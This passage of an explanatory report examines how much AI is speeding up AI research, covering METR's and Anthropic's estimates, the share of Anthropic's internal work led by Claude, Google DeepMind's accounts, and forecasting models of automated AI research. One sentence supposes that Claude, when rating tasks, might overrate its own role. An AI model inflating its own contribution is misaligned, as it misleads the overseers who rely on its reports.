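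METR's attribution is open to dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, and concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. For example, if labour and compute increase by the same factor, labour contributes 55 percent of the gain, so AI's share falls from METR's 80 percent to 44 percent (55 percent of 80 percent).

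Tadepalli's argument lowers the estimate of how much AI directly helps researchers. It lowers the estimate of total feedback less, because by his account Anthropic has reason to buy the extra compute when AI makes its researchers more productive. This resembles the economic loop in Davidson and colleagues' model, although Anthropic might have bought much of the compute anyway.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling to the help that researchers must be getting. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

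1. Capability depends on both methods and training compute. If each contributed half of past growth and compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speedup, so by four to nine times.
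3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is a tenfold increase, close to the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic staff informally report.

This is an estimate of how much AI multiplies researchers' labour, which is closely related to the gain, a. To calculate a, researchers would also need to know how much AI capability rose on Burtsev's scale over the period of that speedup. The hardening rate and closure would have to come from other data. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which suggests neither is yet a severe constraint. However, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

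The difference between speed and feedback also matters for safety policy. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic's policy has a threshold that the company meets if it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. A lab could meet this threshold with an R_AI below 1, or have an R_AI above 1 for some time before meeting it.

### Work led by AI and work that gets through

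Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research is done by AI. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as one of three measurements that could help the public follow what happens inside labs. The other two concern how AI agents are overseen and how compute is divided.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its research and development. The company compiled about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages from July 2026 and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

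In August 2026, Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. If Claude overrates its own role, these figures are too high, but a bias that was also present in February would not explain such a large rise.

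The index measures delegation, not the gain or closure. Burtsev stresses that a lab can have high closure even with many people involved, as long as they check and use AI-generated work efficiently. A lab that delegates almost everything can still have low closure if most of the results fail.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code, which is a more direct sign of limited closure. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, which describes how the slow parts of a process limit the benefit of speeding up the rest. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project gets only about 1.8 times faster. But the article doesn't give a figure for the share of potential gains that Anthropic loses.

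Results are weaker in tests of whole research projects. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to discover a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the original method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, but the best achieved only 15 percent of the original method's improvement.

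This result covers one invention, so it gives only a rough idea of how well AI can develop new methods. It is also compatible with Anthropic's index. An AI system can lead many coding and analysis tasks without being able to come up with an important new method, and a researcher with less routine work can test more ideas. Owen and Bye's test measures what AI can do alone, whereas Burtsev's gain includes the help AI gives to people.

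### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt, the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab attributed one model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

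In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors.

Because the definition is so broad, both accounts can be true. AI assistance may have offset the rising difficulty of research, keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. In Burtsev's model, though, an R_AI of 1 is enough to keep progress steady when staff and compute are fixed. If staff and compute were also growing, as they probably were, steady progress implies an R_AI below 1.

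The October report is better evidence about the speed of progress because it refers to a measured index. Kavukcuoglu's remarks came several weeks later and might reflect newer models, but the news report gives no figure showing an acceleration.

### How little is known about transfer between labs

None of these figures measures K_ij, which is how strongly an improvement at one lab speeds up research at another. Diffusion lags don't measure it either, because they measure how quickly the follower's AI catches up, not how fast its later research goes. A follower could distil a rival's model and close most of the gap without getting any better at research.

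METR's data are weak evidence that Anthropic's improvements don't quickly speed up research at other labs. The estimated speedup falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and one might expect a smaller difference if the benefits spread quickly. But METR says the difference may instead arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

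AI coding tools could plausibly carry progress from one lab to another. The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, produces 2.6 million public code contributions a week on GitHub, or 4.5 percent of the total. People outside Anthropic therefore use its AI on a large scale, but most public code has nothing to do with AI research. A lab can also use its strongest models internally before selling them, or never sell them. This increases how much its AI helps its own research, while competitors work with older tools.

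The flow of ideas from followers back to leaders is especially hard to observe. Outsiders could see that Moonshot had adopted DeepSeek's attention technique, but the leading closed labs do not disclose which ideas they take from open-weight models. In the two-lab example, this flow determines whether the network number is 0.8 or above 1.

Researchers could learn more by comparing labs that adopted a much better AI research tool as soon as it was released with labs that could not, for example because of security rules or export controls. They would measure how much faster each group then improved its methods for the same compute. To fill in a row of Burtsev's matrix, they would need to repeat this for tools and published methods from each of the other labs, including the followers.

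## How well community models predict AI progress

Nobody appears to have published a forecast of AI progress from a community model and then compared it with the outcome. Burtsev offers the dates in his scenarios as demonstrations, and Gan borrowed the speed of the race from another group's scenario. The claim that community models predict better than simpler ones is therefore untested. Some simpler models do have track records, which give an idea of how accurate a community model would have to be to outperform them.

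### What a fair test requires

Researchers would have to give both models the same data and use them to forecast the same thing, such as the best score on an index twelve months later. They would also have to record the forecasts in advance, because anyone who already knows that reasoning models arrived in late 2024 can build a model that appears to predict their arrival.

Extra parameters need a penalty, because a model with more adjustable numbers can fit the past better without forecasting the future better. A common one is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where a lower score is better:

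BIC = n × ln(squared error ÷ n) + k × ln(n)

With 20 data points, an extra parameter is worth including only if it cuts the squared error by about 14 percent. Giving each of the ninety links between ten labs its own parameter would have to cut the error about 700,000-fold, and 20 data points couldn't determine ninety parameters anyway. A community model that researchers can test will need far fewer parameters, perhaps a single catch-up rate for all followers.

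The measure also has to keep the same meaning over time. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR later changed the set of tasks used to measure it. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven systems that METR had scored on both versions, and found that a doubling on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. A horizon that doubled every 7 months on the old scale would therefore double about every 5.8 months on the new scale (95 percent interval 5.0 to 6.9), with no change in the AI systems. The sample is small, but the result suggests that part of the speed-up described in *METR Time Horizons*, which compares the old 7-month estimate with newer and faster ones, could come from the change of tasks.

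### How extrapolated trends have done

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic test of trends in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They fitted curves to the older models in a set of 38 language models and used them to predict the newer models' benchmark scores. Some methods predicted the score directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either a rating based on users' preferences or a combined score from several benchmarks. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) for the best models of each period, in percentage points.

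| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| User ratings | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method used only the date and past scores. The test included few frontier models, so the exact ranking of methods is unreliable, but this simple method is a useful standard. A community model that needs data on staff, chips and publications should have a smaller error.

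Pimpale and colleagues also made real forecasts of benchmark scores for January 2026. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered some of the same questions in a survey, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the outcomes. The benchmarks cover software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified), hacking contests (Cybench), machine learning engineering (RE-Bench, where 1 is a human expert's score), hard mathematics (FrontierMath) and computer use (OSWorld).

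| Benchmark | Trend forecast | Median survey forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | | 60% | 72.6% |

The trend forecast was slightly more accurate than the survey on two benchmarks and much less accurate on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench comparison is a bit unfair, because the trend forecast assumed a simple setup without much tuning and the outcome covers only five of the seven tasks. The survey's largest miss was on revenue, where the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion and the real figure was $30.4 billion.

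Extrapolating trends is least accurate when the rate of progress changes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, warns that real forecasts will have larger errors than its own extrapolation. Forecasts based on judgement can fail in the same way. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecasts from mid-January already looked much too conservative by early March. Future forecasts of this kind will be harder to score because, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

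### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a much more detailed rival. It describes one leading developer and forecasts when AI will take over the developer's coding, then its choice of experiments, and finally all of its research. Its core is close to the idea production function:

dA/dt = research taste × experiment throughput × A^(1 − β)

A is again the efficiency of methods. Experiment throughput combines experiment compute with coding labour, including AI coders, using the same kind of formula as Whitfill and Wu. At the median setting, compute and labour are slight complements (an elasticity of substitution of 0.87). Research taste measures how much the developer learns from each experiment. As effective compute grows, AI automates more coding tasks and its research taste improves, and both make A grow faster.

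The December 2025 version extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute full coding automation requires. With median settings, it predicted a "superhuman coder" in December 2031, five years later than the model behind AI 2027, a scenario the same group published in April 2025. About two of the five years came from a smaller estimated effect of early automation, partly because the old model had left out diminishing returns and contained a bug. Including compute for experiments added about one more year. The group said that changes to the model moved its views more than new evidence did.

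In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland then shortened their forecasts for the "Automated Coder", the point where a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete, had grown faster than they expected. Kokotajlo had also cut the time horizon he thought necessary for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

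The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, 2026), changed the dates only slightly but added two other ways to set the requirement, from company revenue and from coding uplift. Uplift is how many times faster engineers work with AI. The update includes a three-parameter model in which uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's values are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If uplift today were only 1.04, roughly his lower bound, the date would be about April 2030.

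The update describes this small model's results as similar to the full model's. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) supports the same point. Its author, Thomas Kwa, counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and uses 8. In his version, people do only the tasks that AI cannot, so if AI can do a fraction f of the work, each remaining task gets 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as much human labour:

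dA/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^a × C^z × A^(1 − β)

L is now human labour and C is compute, while a and z set how much each contributes. The fraction f rises along an S-shaped curve with effective compute. The median simulation reaches 99 percent automation in late 2032.

Models can agree without being accurate, especially when they share inputs and assumptions. Kwa would like to test his model on data from before 2026 but thinks this is probably impossible, because AI automated so little research before 2025. The August forecasts are also conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, so if governments slow AI down, nobody will be able to grade these forecasts directly.

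In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By August, they had raised the estimate to roughly 70 to 90 percent. The scenario's forecast of 85 percent on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025 was too high (the actual score was 74.5 percent), while its forecast of $18 billion in revenue for OpenAI was slightly too low (the actual figure was about $20 billion).

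The scenario also makes two predictions about the field as a whole, which is unusual. It had the other leading companies 3 to 9 months behind the first, but its authors estimate that the real lead among US companies is 0 to 2 months. It put the best Chinese company about six months behind, which they consider basically right, citing a gap of about four months on Epoch AI's index. A community model should be good at this kind of forecast, although these predictions came from a story rather than from equations for how labs learn from one another.

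### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which lets AI take over more work. This raises output, which pays for more investment. A single imaginary planner chooses all the spending to maximise the value of people's consumption over time.

Real firms do not count all the spillovers from their research. GATE has an optional correction that lets the user set a gap between the total return on research and the part that investors count. For example, if a $60 million project would bring society $100 million but investors count only $40 million of that, they may turn it down. The correction makes the planner invest less, as firms would.

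This represents one effect of spillovers, but not the movement of ideas. GATE cannot show which lab benefits, how long the others take to catch up or what happens when a company stops publishing. Epoch AI chose a planner partly to avoid arbitrary assumptions about market structure. That is reasonable for a model of economic growth, but it means GATE leaves out most of what makes a community model different.

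No published work seems to test GATE's forecasts against later data. With its median settings, GATE predicts artificial general intelligence in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. An earlier, related model, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, originally predicted 2040. Compute and methods then improved faster than its inputs assumed, and with updated inputs it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s. A model with a sensible structure can still be wrong by a decade because its inputs are themselves forecasts.

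### Smooth indices and bursty tasks

Yin and Wang found that records on individual tasks come in clusters, yet broad indices of AI capability often rise almost in a straight line. Averaging can explain this. Suppose an index is the average of five tasks, and each task jumps once from 20 to 80 points. If the jumps are spread evenly over time, the index rises in five regular steps of 12 points.

| Month | Index if one task jumps each month | Index if all five jump in month 3 |
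|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 32 | 20 |
| 2 | 44 | 20 |
| 3 | 56 | 80 |
| 4 | 68 | 80 |
| 5 | 80 | 80 |

Every task has the same burst in both columns. In the first, the average hides them.

More generally, let s be the standard deviation of one task's monthly gain and c the correlation between the gains of any two tasks. For an average of n tasks:

Standard deviation of the index's gain = s × √(c + (1 − c) ÷ n)

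An index of 38 tasks is 16 percent as jumpy as a single task if the tasks are uncorrelated, but 56 percent as jumpy if their correlation is 0.3. At that correlation, adding more tasks hardly makes the index smoother. An index therefore stops being smooth when one cause, such as a general training method spreading through the field, improves performance on many tasks at once.

AI progress may have sped up in 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 38 benchmarks into one fitted scale and finds that growth at the frontier rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. A straight line fitted to data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar break in METR's time horizons in October 2024, and links the acceleration to reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement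 learning.

The two breaks may not be independent evidence. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a shared measurement problem could explain both, since developers and testers choose benchmarks with current AI models in mind. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also falsely detected acceleration in 38 percent of simulated histories that had none. A smooth index doesn't count much against community models, nor does a burst on one task count much for them, because either pattern can come from one lab or from many.

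### What simple trends can and cannot answer

Extrapolating a trend is a strong choice for someone who only wants to know how capable the best AI will be next year, because it needs few assumptions and its errors are known. Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounts for roughly 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, which suggests that a forecaster who gets compute right will get most of the answer right. A community model could still help by explaining why companies buy so much compute, but a forecaster can see how fast compute has grown recently from a chart.

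Trends are much less useful when conditions change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. A chip shortage, for example, could stop training compute from growing. On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year, or about 0.3 with training compute held fixed. By the paper's conversion to time horizons, three more years on trend would make the tasks AI can complete about 440 times as long, compared with about 28 times with fixed training compute. The second figure is very uncertain (it could be anywhere from 3 to 250), and a shortage would probably slow research on methods too.

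A single-lab model can handle that case because compute is one of its inputs. It works less well if the leading lab closes or everybody stops publishing. A community model should work better in those cases, if its links between labs are roughly right.

### Different models that fit the same past

Past data can't easily show whether a community model is right about what drives AI progress. Compute, staff, papers and investment all grew together, so a researcher can attribute most of the progress to any one of them and still fit the data. Economists call this an identification problem.

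Suppose an index has risen by 10 points a year, while compute doubled twice a year and the stock of shared methods doubled once a year. Compute could account for all of the rise in one model, while shared methods account for most of it in another.

| | Compute model | Sharing model |
|---|---|---|
| Points for each doubling of compute | 5 | 2 |
| Points for each doubling of shared methods | 0 | 6 |
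| Yearly progress in the past | 10 | 10 |
| Next year, if the stock of shared methods stops growing | 10 | 4 |
| Next year, if compute stops growing | 0 | 6 |

The models agree about every past year and disagree completely about what to worry about. More years of the same growth wouldn't help.

Gaps in public data make this worse. Costa examined 62 AI systems and found that only seven had both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Compute figures were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, and none of the 35 open-weight systems had a time horizon. The sample isn't complete, but it shows why researchers struggle to compare how closed and open developers use compute to build systems that can complete longer tasks.

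*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that several growth curves fit the time-horizon data about equally well. The choice of curve matters a lot for the AI Futures Model, where one parameter controls whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. According to METR, changing that parameter could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

### Events that could separate the models

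Researchers can learn more from events that change one input and leave the others mostly unchanged. For example, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. If compute is nearly all that matters, Chinese labs should have fallen behind in proportion to the chips they lost. If published methods and open weights matter a lot, those labs should have kept up better, especially with methods that work at small scale. But companies stockpiled chips and rented others abroad, and the rules changed several times, so it is hard to measure even how much compute the labs lost.

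A sudden release of model weights tests the effect of sharing more directly. In March 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online, about a week after Meta had announced it for approved researchers. A community model would predict faster progress at small developers that had no base model of their own, and less change at labs that had one. But the leak came a few months after ChatGPT, when money and people were already entering the field quickly, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs.

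Only a long pause at the leading lab could show how much its followers depend on it. Epoch AI reports that its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. Suppose that one follower makes no discoveries of its own and closes a quarter of its gap to the leader each month, that another advances at the same speed without any help, and that the leader then stops.

| Length of pause | Gain of the dependent follower | Gain of the independent follower | Difference |
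|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.0 points | 2.3 points | 0.3 |
| 6 months | 3.8 points | 7.0 points | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 4.5 points | 14.0 points | 9.5 |

Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the model o1-mini is about 5 points wide. A two-month pause would therefore show almost nothing, because a follower that depends on the leader would still be absorbing the leader's earlier work.

No published study seems to have used export controls, a leak or a pause to compare a community model's forecasts with a simpler model's. The closest evidence comes from smaller settings where organisers or experimenters changed access themselves, such as Yin and Wang's programming contests and Park and colleagues' teams of AI agents. Those results show that sharing can change the rate of progress, but not that anyone can forecast its effect among companies.

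The simple catch-up equation predicts that a follower's lag in months shrinks for a while after the leader speeds up, then returns to its old length. A trend through the best scores doesn't predict the lag. If the frontier did accelerate in 2024, researchers could make a first, retrospective check using the release dates and scores of open-weight models from the following year. The next acceleration could provide a proper test if someone writes down the expected lags beforehand.
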